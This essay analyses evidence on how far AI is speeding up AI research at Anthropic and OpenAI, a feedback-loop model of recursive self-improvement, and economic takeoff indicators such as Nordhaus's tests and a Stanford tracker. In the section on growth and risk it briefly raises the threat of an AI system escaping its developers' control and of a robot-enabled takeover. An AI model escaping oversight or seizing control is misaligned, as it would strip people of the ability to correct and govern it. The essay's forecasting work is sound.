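Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It is some evidence of a speed-up, since a company would have little reason to let Claude lead work that people could do faster. But it doesn't measure the size of the speed-up. By Amdahl's law, doing 26% of the work instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most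 of the remaining work, or smaller, because a person still has to supervise the tasks that Claude leads.

Anthropic relied on its employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic finds this estimate plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

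The wording about projects they would have been doing anyway matters a lot. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Counting that as four years of labour saved would greatly overstate the gain in productivity, because nobody would have spent four years on it. Anthropic had put such work off for a long time, presumably because it was worth less than what the engineers were doing instead.

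### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's main claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can carry out clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

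"Can carry out" here allows for human help. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, running programs and using tools. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. A human intern also needs help, so this doesn't contradict the claim, but any calculation of the speed-up should include the time people spend supervising the agents.

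OpenAI also reported that by mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, a ratio that had been below one before June. These figures measure the researchers' use of AI, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the count, and careless spending would raise the $600 figure.

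The number of experiments per researcher, which is closer to a measure of output, reached a record in August. But OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so AI help was not the only possible cause.

OpenAI sorted the text the agents produced by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August. Writing code was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring training runs had grown notably by August, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It also says that the overall pace of progress probably won't match these figures, which is consistent with Amdahl's law.

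Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly, because Anthropic reports the share of work at each level of automation, while OpenAI reports how much text its agents write for each type of work. Both drew on Epoch AI, which has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one.

### People misjudge their own speed

An outside experiment gives reason to distrust estimates like Anthropic's fourfold figure. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks their projects needed, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut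 the time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers today, because the trial was small, the tools are now old, and the programmers knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Their misjudgment of their own speed is more worrying, because newer models don't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. The programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers did the same, the true speed-up in March was about 2.7 times rather than 4, though their error may not have been the same size.

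METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but ran into a selection problem. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. This left the tasks where AI helped least, so the experiment probably underestimated its benefit. The programmers' reluctance is weak evidence that the tools had become more useful, or at least that people liked them more.

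*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that when METR returned to surveying people in 2026, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's staff may have better models and more practice with them, and they may also be more enthusiastic about their employer's product.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research. It judged the report's staff survey to be weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also criticised the report for neglecting the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. This second criticism seems right. By Amdahl's law, AI that sped up 95% of the work tenfold would make research nearly seven times as fast, even though people still did the other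 5%.

In early 2026, Todd thought that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. This estimate comes closer to measuring the whole research process than employees' self-reports do, but it compares two periods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI help.

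### What AI still does badly

In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers about which parts of their job AI could take over. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports that they thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected near-term automation to focus on coding. Most also predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research. Since then, models have gone from low single digits to nearly full marks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The researchers were right that coding would come first, but it is less clear whether it has sped up AI research as much as they predicted.

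Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction between executing and choosing. It tests each new model by having it make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gains depends on how slow the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. But the test sets the goal and the scoring method in advance, and models are now clearly better than people at work like that.

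A more open-ended test used the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. Claude agents designed their own experiments and reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The high score may mean less than it seems, however, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

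Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the human had the better idea. The best model's idea was rated better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

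In these cases, the human had chosen badly. In another 127 cases where the human's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were bad and the rest were strong, a model like this would do better than the human about 24% of the time. Researchers would benefit from consulting it, but a laboratory that let it make every decision would probably do worse.

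A list of tasks may also miss some of the difficulty of research. The online essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that a big research project contains a lot of "dark matter" that fits no category. It concludes that AI is unlikely to take over research by completing longer and longer tasks on its own, and that people and AI working together is more promising for now. If that is right, an index built from task records will overstate how much of the research AI does, because nobody records the dark matter as tasks.

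Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer are rare, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. This is its response to the objection that the work left to people is the work that counts. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement, each person could direct far more work than before, and the company thinks this is enough to imply compounding acceleration.

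The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second half doesn't follow. If setting directions is 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes up to 20 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but it would happen only once. For the acceleration to compound, each new model would have to reduce the remaining 5% or improve research in some other way.

### Three links in the loop

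In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors work out how strong AI's contribution to AI progress would have to be for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the contribution alone speeds up progress, with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to one that has fully automated that process.

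They divide the feedback loop into three links:

1. More research effort makes software more efficient. The strength of this link is r, the returns to research effort.
2. More efficient software makes models more capable.
3. More capable models add research effort.

Each link's strength is the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three strengths. If it is above 1, each gain in capability leads to a larger one, and if it is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one.

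For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r about 1. For the second, they assume that better software has the same effect as more training compute. On past data, tripling either would add about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They have almost no evidence on the third link, so they instead calculate how strong it would need to be, and find that one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

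They then compare this with what seems to have happened. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the March poll suggests, productivity has risen by about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That is below 15%, even though they think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. At 15% per point, the staff would now be about nine times as productive.

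A feedback loop can matter even if it isn't self-sustaining. At 9% per point, one extra ECI point would eventually bring a further gain of a little over half a point, which would bring a further third of a point, and so on, with each gain smaller than the last. Including the original point, the total would be about 2.3 points, so feedback would more than double the original improvement.

How much weight can the comparison of 9% with 15% bear? Not much, because reasonable changes to the inputs move the result in both directions. The first row below gives the published calculation, and the other rows are arithmetic with the same formula:

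| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Staff account for only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% |

The second row reflects Cunningham and colleagues' own point that making staff four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs chips. The tenfold rate in the third row comes from an estimate they list but don't use, for all software improvements together. At that rate, the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would make r lower. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold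 in six months.

The fourth row is an extreme case, but it shows how an average can mislead. Early models added almost nothing to research productivity and recent ones add much more, so the latest ECI point is probably worth more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this link has been getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

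The loop was probably not self-sustaining in mid-2026, mainly because the fourfold estimate is likely too high and chips limit what extra labour can do. That conclusion is quite uncertain. Breaking the loop into links is more useful than the conclusion itself, because it shows that the third link is the one to measure.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, which is a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Making it a thousand times as efficient still gives slightly less than a 2-fold gain, and no improvement to that process alone could give more. This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law, applied to compute instead of time. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary burst of this kind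 a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

### What to measure next

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release, and they can pick figures that make their products or their caution look good.

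Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators and explain how each could mislead. Several would help to fill the gap between the share of code and the speed-up of research:

- How researchers spend their time, recorded by software. A shift from writing code to checking AI's work would be strong evidence of automation, though such software would miss any thinking that people do away from the screen, and employees may object to it.
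- How a company divides its compute between activities. Automation should move compute towards running AI systems that do research.
- Compute's share of research spending, which should rise if machines are replacing staff.
- How people working with AI compare with people alone and AI alone on the same research tasks. If AI does as well without people as with them, more of the work is ready for automation.
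- How often AI's research output turns out to have defects, and whether a person had reviewed it.

Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers at AI laboratories from public profiles, but it may be a poor early indicator of automation. Chan and colleagues warn that the number might stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete. As long as some steps need a person, AI makes each person more valuable, so a company may want more of them.

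They also want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research, since AI could speed up one more than the other. Capabilities are easier to score, and so easier for AI to improve. Raj reports that in one week of July 2026, safety received about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and about 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI. The higher share in AI-run research is mildly encouraging, but safety work often needs less compute, so these figures do not show how much either kind of research has sped up.

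None of the 14 indicators measures the third link directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate it more directly. The easier way is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would indicate how much extra researchers help when compute is fixed, although managers may be no better at such guesses than METR's programmers were. The better way is a randomised trial, in which a company could give a new model to half of its research teams a month before the rest and compare what the two groups achieved. The estimate would be rough, because a month is short for research and teams share their results. But the trial would compare a better model with a slightly worse one, so the company would not need to find researchers willing to work without AI.

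## Whether AI ability turns into economic growth

Even if an AI laboratory doubled the pace of its own research next month, national economic statistics would probably look the same for some time. The laboratory would soon have better models, but hospitals, builders and law firms would still have to find uses for them. Davidson therefore separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, and the two bring different risks.

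Some risks need only a very capable system and somebody to run it. The system might escape its developers' control while still doing research inside the company, or a criminal might use it to break into banks. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the features of an economy that delay AI's benefits may make such harms arrive sooner. Growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of necessary production steps, but damage to a single step can be very costly. AI that was superhuman at software engineering and ordinary at everything else would add little to output, yet it could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

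Other risks depend on AI spreading through the economy. AI would cause mass unemployment only if employers in many industries used it to replace people. The risk that governments would neglect citizens whose work they no longer needed also depends on such replacement. A takeover that relied on robots and automated factories could happen only after someone had built them. Growth statistics might give useful warning of these risks, but probably not of an escaped AI system or a criminal's misuse of one.

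### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that information technology was about to make the American economy grow much faster. He calls this a singularity and dates it from when growth passes 20% a year.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital such as computers and software. Labour grows slowly, if at all, while information capital improves quickly. Long-run growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, the quantity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure inside AI companies. If it is above 1, firms can keep replacing labour with information capital, which then produces more information capital, and growth rises without limit. If it is below 1, labour limits growth, and better computers eventually add almost nothing. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology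 that improved by 10% a year, growth exceeded the range of the chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose very fast, although nearly all income by then went to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus checked for six signs, using data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Sign | Why a singularity would produce it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Otherwise labour would hold growth back | Ambiguous, since estimates of the elasticity are close to 1 |
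| Productivity growth accelerates | This is the main effect of a singularity | Failed. Growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital gets a rising share of income | Machines would do more of the work | Passed, with a rise of nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Information capital would pile up | Failed. The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
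| Information technology is a rising share of all capital | It would displace other equipment | Passed, though the share of computers had recently fallen |
| Productivity accelerates in other industries | Official figures may miss improvements in information technology, but its users would still benefit | Failed. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration |

He then extended the trends behind the two passes. In his simulation, the rise in growth became obvious once capital received about 80% of income. At the recent rate, capital's share of American income would reach that level around 2100. Information technology would need more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

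This extrapolation assumes that the trends will continue at a steady pace, when the question is whether they will speed up. It also predates ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, so it provides little evidence about that technology. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum discussion of the paper, one commenter accepted the tests as some evidence against a singularity soon, but thought that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and a very particular picture of how technology changes.

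The failed productivity test is better evidence than the extrapolation. In 2014, productivity was growing more slowly than in the 1950s, which anyone claiming that computers were already driving an explosion in growth would have had to explain. Even the tests that were passed are weak evidence, because Nordhaus accepts that the rise in capital's share has other possible causes, such as housing and measurement errors.

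### The Stanford tracker

In 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* turned Nordhaus's approach into a monthly scoreboard of 12 US indicators. Three come from Nordhaus: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information technology in capital. The Lab first called the scoreboard the Takeoff Tracker, then renamed it the Transformation Tracker.

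The Lab left out Nordhaus's ratio of capital to output because economists can't be sure which way it would move. Nordhaus expected it to rise as capital accumulated, but if each machine produced ever more, the ratio would fall. So one of the three tests he counted as failed may not have failed.

To grade an indicator, the Lab fits a straight-line trend to data from, typically, 1997 to 2019, allowing for the fact that a high year tends to follow another high year. It then simulates many possible histories to see how far the indicator might have wandered by chance. The simulated values for recent years centre on the trend's level in 2010, without any further rise or fall. Finally, the Lab compares the latest one-year average with the simulated values:

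- At or below the 20th percentile, the indicator is contradictory evidence.
- Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, it is neutral.
- From the 80th percentile up to the 95th, it is mild evidence.
- At the 95th percentile or above, it is strong evidence.

These were the readings in the middle of 2026:

| Indicator | Grade |
|---|---|
| Growth in output | Neutral |
| Growth in total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital do not explain) | Neutral |
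| Growth in output per hour of work | Neutral |
| Ten-year interest rates after inflation | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share along the whole supply chain, for electronics | Neutral |
| The same share for whichever industry has the highest | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
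| Software and research as a share of all fixed assets | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates. The supply-chain measures calculate the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, including at the suppliers and their own suppliers. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making more machines with no paid human labour at any stage.

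Both "strong" grades depend heavily on holding the trend flat after 2010. Suppose capital's share of income had been rising by 0.2 percentage points a year since 1997 and stood at 38% in 2010. If that rise continued, the share would reach 41.2% in 2026, and the tracker would compare that with 38%. An old trend can therefore earn a high grade just by continuing. The Lab does this on purpose, because it regards a persistent rise in capital's share as a step towards an automated economy. This is defensible, but the Lab itself notes that both "strong" indicators are continuing their historical upward trends, so they are very little help in working out what AI has changed.

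Chance explains some of the other grades. Five of the 12 indicators scored mild or strong, but about 2.4 would have done so even if every indicator had stayed at its 2010 level apart from ordinary fluctuations, because a fifth of the simulated values lie above the 80th percentile. Of the three "mild" indicators, the shares of software and information-processing equipment were recovering from earlier falls, and electricity generation rose only slightly. A boom in building data centres would produce changes like these even if the data centres never made the rest of the economy more productive.

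The Lab saw "no decisive evidence" of an economic takeoff, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab repeated that verdict on 1 July 2026. Others see early signs. In March, Imas (2026) changed his mind in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* after a large upward revision to the official figures, which he believed showed some gains from AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It reports measurable gains in narrow tasks but "early and mixed" evidence for the whole economy. These views are compatible with a neutral grade, because AI could be adding a few tenths of a percentage point to productivity growth while total growth stays well within its usual range.

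National totals can also miss large effects on particular people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT came out, while employment in the least exposed has grown by 2% a year. Among workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2% a year in the least exposed. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to this pattern, and one of the studies the Lab reviews finds that remote work can explain a similar pattern in hiring.

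### Invention, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that economic effects will lag far behind capability. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers can invent new AI methods quickly.
2. A method has economic value only after someone turns it into a product that works reliably. Developers learn much of what they need for this from real use, where mistakes can cost money or lives.
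3. Adoption takes longer still, because people and organisations have to change how they work, and often the rules they work under.
4. Faster invention does not shorten the later stages by much.
5. So AI will transform the economy over decades.

Electricity is the standard precedent for the third premise. It did little for productivity for nearly forty years after the first power stations opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before electric motors helped much. The second premise is strongest in fields like medicine, where a hospital can't learn how a diagnostic tool fails just by running it repeatedly on a computer, and weaker for software that a program can test.

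The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Earlier inventions couldn't help with their own adoption, but a capable AI system could write the software needed to connect it to a company's systems, train the staff and learn existing procedures. If AI could replace a remote worker without any change to the job, adopting it might be more like hiring than like rebuilding a factory. But such a system would have to be much more dependable than today's, and a safety record in hospitals can only be built up through use.

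So far, firms' adoption of AI looks gradual. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a Census survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, about 6 percentage points a year, it would take another 13 years for every firm to make any use of AI. This is a rough estimate, because adoption usually speeds up and then slows down. Surveys also differ in whom they ask and what counts as use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes adoption by firms as widespread in the surveys it follows, but some recent ones show a fall in the share of people using AI at work. Firms also expect to use robots and autonomous vehicles much more in three years than they do now.

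More activity doesn't always lead to proportionally more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. If coding made up about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, Amdahl's law would give a 30% rise in releases. That share is plausible, though a 180% rise in activity does not necessarily mean that coding became 2.8 times as fast. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests that limited demand for new software is a further constraint.

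The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI can speed up AI research without being widely adopted. A laboratory can invent a method, build it into a research tool and start using it within the same company. It doesn't have to persuade a hospital or wait for a regulator, and its staff know how the tool works. By Anthropic's rating, the share of its research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% in six months of 2026, far faster than American firms in general took up AI. The two figures measure different things, since a firm counts as using AI however little it uses it. Customers' limited demand for software also matters little to a laboratory, because a tool that speeds up its research is worth having even if nobody else uses it.

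This reply is convincing for software, so Narayanan and Kapoor's premises could all hold for hospitals and law firms while capabilities grew rapidly inside one company. It is less convincing for chips and money, because a laboratory needs revenue to pay for its next data centre, and most revenue depends on customers finding the product useful. Slow adoption could therefore slow capability growth too, though only after the laboratory had spent what investors were already willing to give it. A gap like the one between coding and releases also exists inside the laboratory, because research code is of little use until somebody has tested it and interpreted the results.

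### Vinding's falling growth rates

If machine thinking could drive explosive growth, some of the effect should perhaps have appeared already. Vinding's case for his Model 2, in which many bottlenecks limit progress, relies heavily on the absence of any such effect so far. World economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% a year in the 2010s, while computers went from rare machines to essential tools in nearly every branch of science and engineering.

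Vinding also notes that world output has doubled about three times since 1960, yet growth is now slower than it was at the start. By the estimates he uses, every earlier run of three doublings ended with faster growth than it began with. The three doublings before the Industrial Revolution took from about 600 BC to 1715. Growth in energy use and in the speed of the best supercomputers has slowed as well. Vinding calls each of these facts weak evidence by itself but thinks that together they give considerable reason for doubt.

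Slower population growth explains a good part of the slowdown in output growth. Population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s and by a little over 1% in the 2010s. When fewer workers are added, output grows more slowly, even if output per worker rises as fast as before. AI that could do people's jobs would remove this limit, so slower population growth would be a poor guide to output growth once such AI existed.

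The strength of Vinding's argument also depends on which version of the explosion model he is arguing against. In one version, human thinking holds back progress in proportion to how much of it people still have to do. Growth should then have risen steadily as computers took over more tasks, so the falling growth rates are fair evidence against this version. They are weak evidence against the version in which growth rises sharply only once no necessary step needs a person, because no past tool has replaced the researcher.

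### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a detailed economic model for the late-rise version in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest ones, which they call weak links, limit total output. For example, a bakery with many bakers but only one oven is limited by the oven.

Suppose machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

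(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy's spending that goes on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the tasks strong complements. The table gives the factor for that value and two higher ones:

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
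| Thinking work (about a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Everything | No limit | No limit | No limit |

With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive thinking machines would make the economy only about a fifth larger. If they arrived gradually over ten years, they would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth, which would then fall back. The computers of the past sixty years did far less than such machines would, so we shouldn't expect to see explosive growth in the statistics. This answers most of Vinding's point about growth.

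If weak links were strong enough to hide the effect of computers on growth, they would also hold back the effect of AI until machines could do physical work as well. Anyone who explains the past this way but expects explosive growth soon therefore needs a reason why weak links would quickly stop limiting growth. The most likely reason is that AI researchers and engineers would design robots to do the remaining tasks, but factories would still have to build those robots.

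Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on American history. They estimate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. They calculate that without new automation after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

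Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated each year, a method they call "heroic". Their results are sensitive to these estimates. For private business, they estimate that the machines' advantage is at least 3.6 percentage points a year, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate. The draft is preliminary, and they warn that the numbers may change.

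Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which make more automation possible. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be on the old trend. They run the model with three assumptions about the long run. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people and growth ends up very low. In the third, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The three paths look the same for about 75 years, so in such a world growth statistics could not show which one we were on during that time.

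In a faster scenario, machines improve everywhere as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. The American economy doesn't seem to be on this path yet, since the Stanford tracker shows output growing at about its historical average.

Both scenarios base their speed on the past, which is what critics dispute most. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that growth in Jones's fastest case is only 13% in 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, and expects AI to automate tasks earlier than Jones allows for. An older report, Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considered whether growth could reach 30% a year and whether a few unautomated tasks would prevent it. It concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible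 but far from certain".

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider dispute to how seriously people take weak links. That seems right, but the disagreement over speed would remain even if everyone accepted Jones and Tonetti's formula. At a σ of 0.3, raising the automated share of the economy from 95% to 99% would double output, from 3.6 times today's level to 7.2 times. That would add under 2 percentage points to annual growth if it took forty years, and about 19 if it took four. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace of automation from seventy years in which people did nearly all the inventing, and capable AI would be more likely to change that pace than any other part of their model.

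## Which observations tell the rival models apart

Growth statistics could not distinguish between the three futures in Jones and Tonetti's model for about 75 years. Other measurements might do better, but only where the rival models of takeoff predict different results. Even an impressive benchmark record doesn't help distinguish between the models if they all predicted it.

### Cruxes and likelihood ratios

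A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. If someone expects a slow takeoff only because she thinks AI research needs ever more chips, then whether it does is a crux for her. It isn't a crux for someone who expects a slow takeoff because he doubts machines will have good research ideas.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation should change a view. It is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance and a slow one 70%. She thinks a certain result has an 80% chance of appearing by 2028 if takeoff will be fast, and a 40% chance if it will be slow, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Out of 100 possible worlds, she should expect:

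| | Result appears | Result doesn't appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Slow takeoff | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 24 in 52, or 46% | 6 in 48, or 12.5% | 30% |

Her probability should rise from 30% to about 46% if the result appears and fall to 12.5% if it doesn't. A quicker way to get the first figure is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 2 here. Odds of 3 to 7 become 6 to 7, or about 46%.

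If the result has a 90% chance of appearing under both hypotheses, it appears in 27 of the 30 fast worlds and 63 of the 70 slow ones. Fast worlds are still 30% of the 90 worlds where it appears, so the result should not change her view, however striking it is.

The share of code that AI writes at Anthropic has grown from low single digits to over 80%, but this may do little to distinguish between fast and slow takeoff. A fast takeoff requires AI to take over coding at some point, and AI would probably take over coding early in a slow takeoff too, because a program can check the results. However, a sceptic who had predicted that AI would not write most of a company's code this decade should change her mind about something. The likelihood ratio depends on what each side would have predicted beforehand.

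When two observations are independent, their ratios multiply. Two results with a ratio of 2 each would raise a probability of 30% to 63%. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index are not independent, since they cover many of the same models and similar kinds of task. Treating a rise in each as separate evidence would count much of the evidence twice.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* objects to relying on single probabilities when the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on up to three others, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6. Likelihood ratios can also be given as ranges. If an observation's ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4, a 30% chance of a fast takeoff could become anything from about 26% to 63%, so it's unclear whether the observation makes a fast takeoff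 more or less likely.

### What fast and slow models predict

In the table below, a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less and comes mainly from AI improving its own software. A slow takeoff lasts decades because several inputs grow slowly. The likelihood ratios in the last column are judgements, because nobody has measured them.

| What to observe | If takeoff will be fast | If takeoff will be slow | How well it separates the two |
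|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to tasks outside training | Broad transfer, or great skill at AI research alone | Skills arrive separately, each with its own training data | Weakly |
| Shape of the capability curve | Each doubling takes less time than the last, over several generations of models | Steady growth, with occasional one-off changes of pace | Weakly for a single bend, moderately for a long run |
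| Returns to research effort (r) | Above 1, even with a fixed stock of chips | Below 1 once the stock of chips is fixed | Fairly strongly, if anyone could measure it well |
| Compute limits | Small experiments are a good guide to large ones | Many of the best ideas show their value only in large experiments | Fairly strongly |
| Research speed-up | Each new model raises research output by more than the one before | The gains level off because of the tasks AI can't do | Strongly in a controlled trial, weakly in a staff survey |
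| Economic indicators | Ordinary until late, then a sharp rise | Ordinary or slowly rising for decades | Very weakly before takeoff |

Benchmark records and economic statistics get a lot of attention, but they are among the weaker ways to tell the rival models apart. For example, the Stanford tracker's readings in 2026 were mostly neutral, but both kinds of model predict ordinary growth at this stage, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

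Broad transfer is weak evidence about takeoff speed because narrow skill at AI research could be enough for a fast takeoff. Even a perfect measurement of r would not settle how disruptive AI progress will be. A low r makes sustained acceleration unlikely, but there could still be a short, very disruptive burst of progress, as in Forethought's example with r at 0.7.

### Separating feedback from other causes of progress

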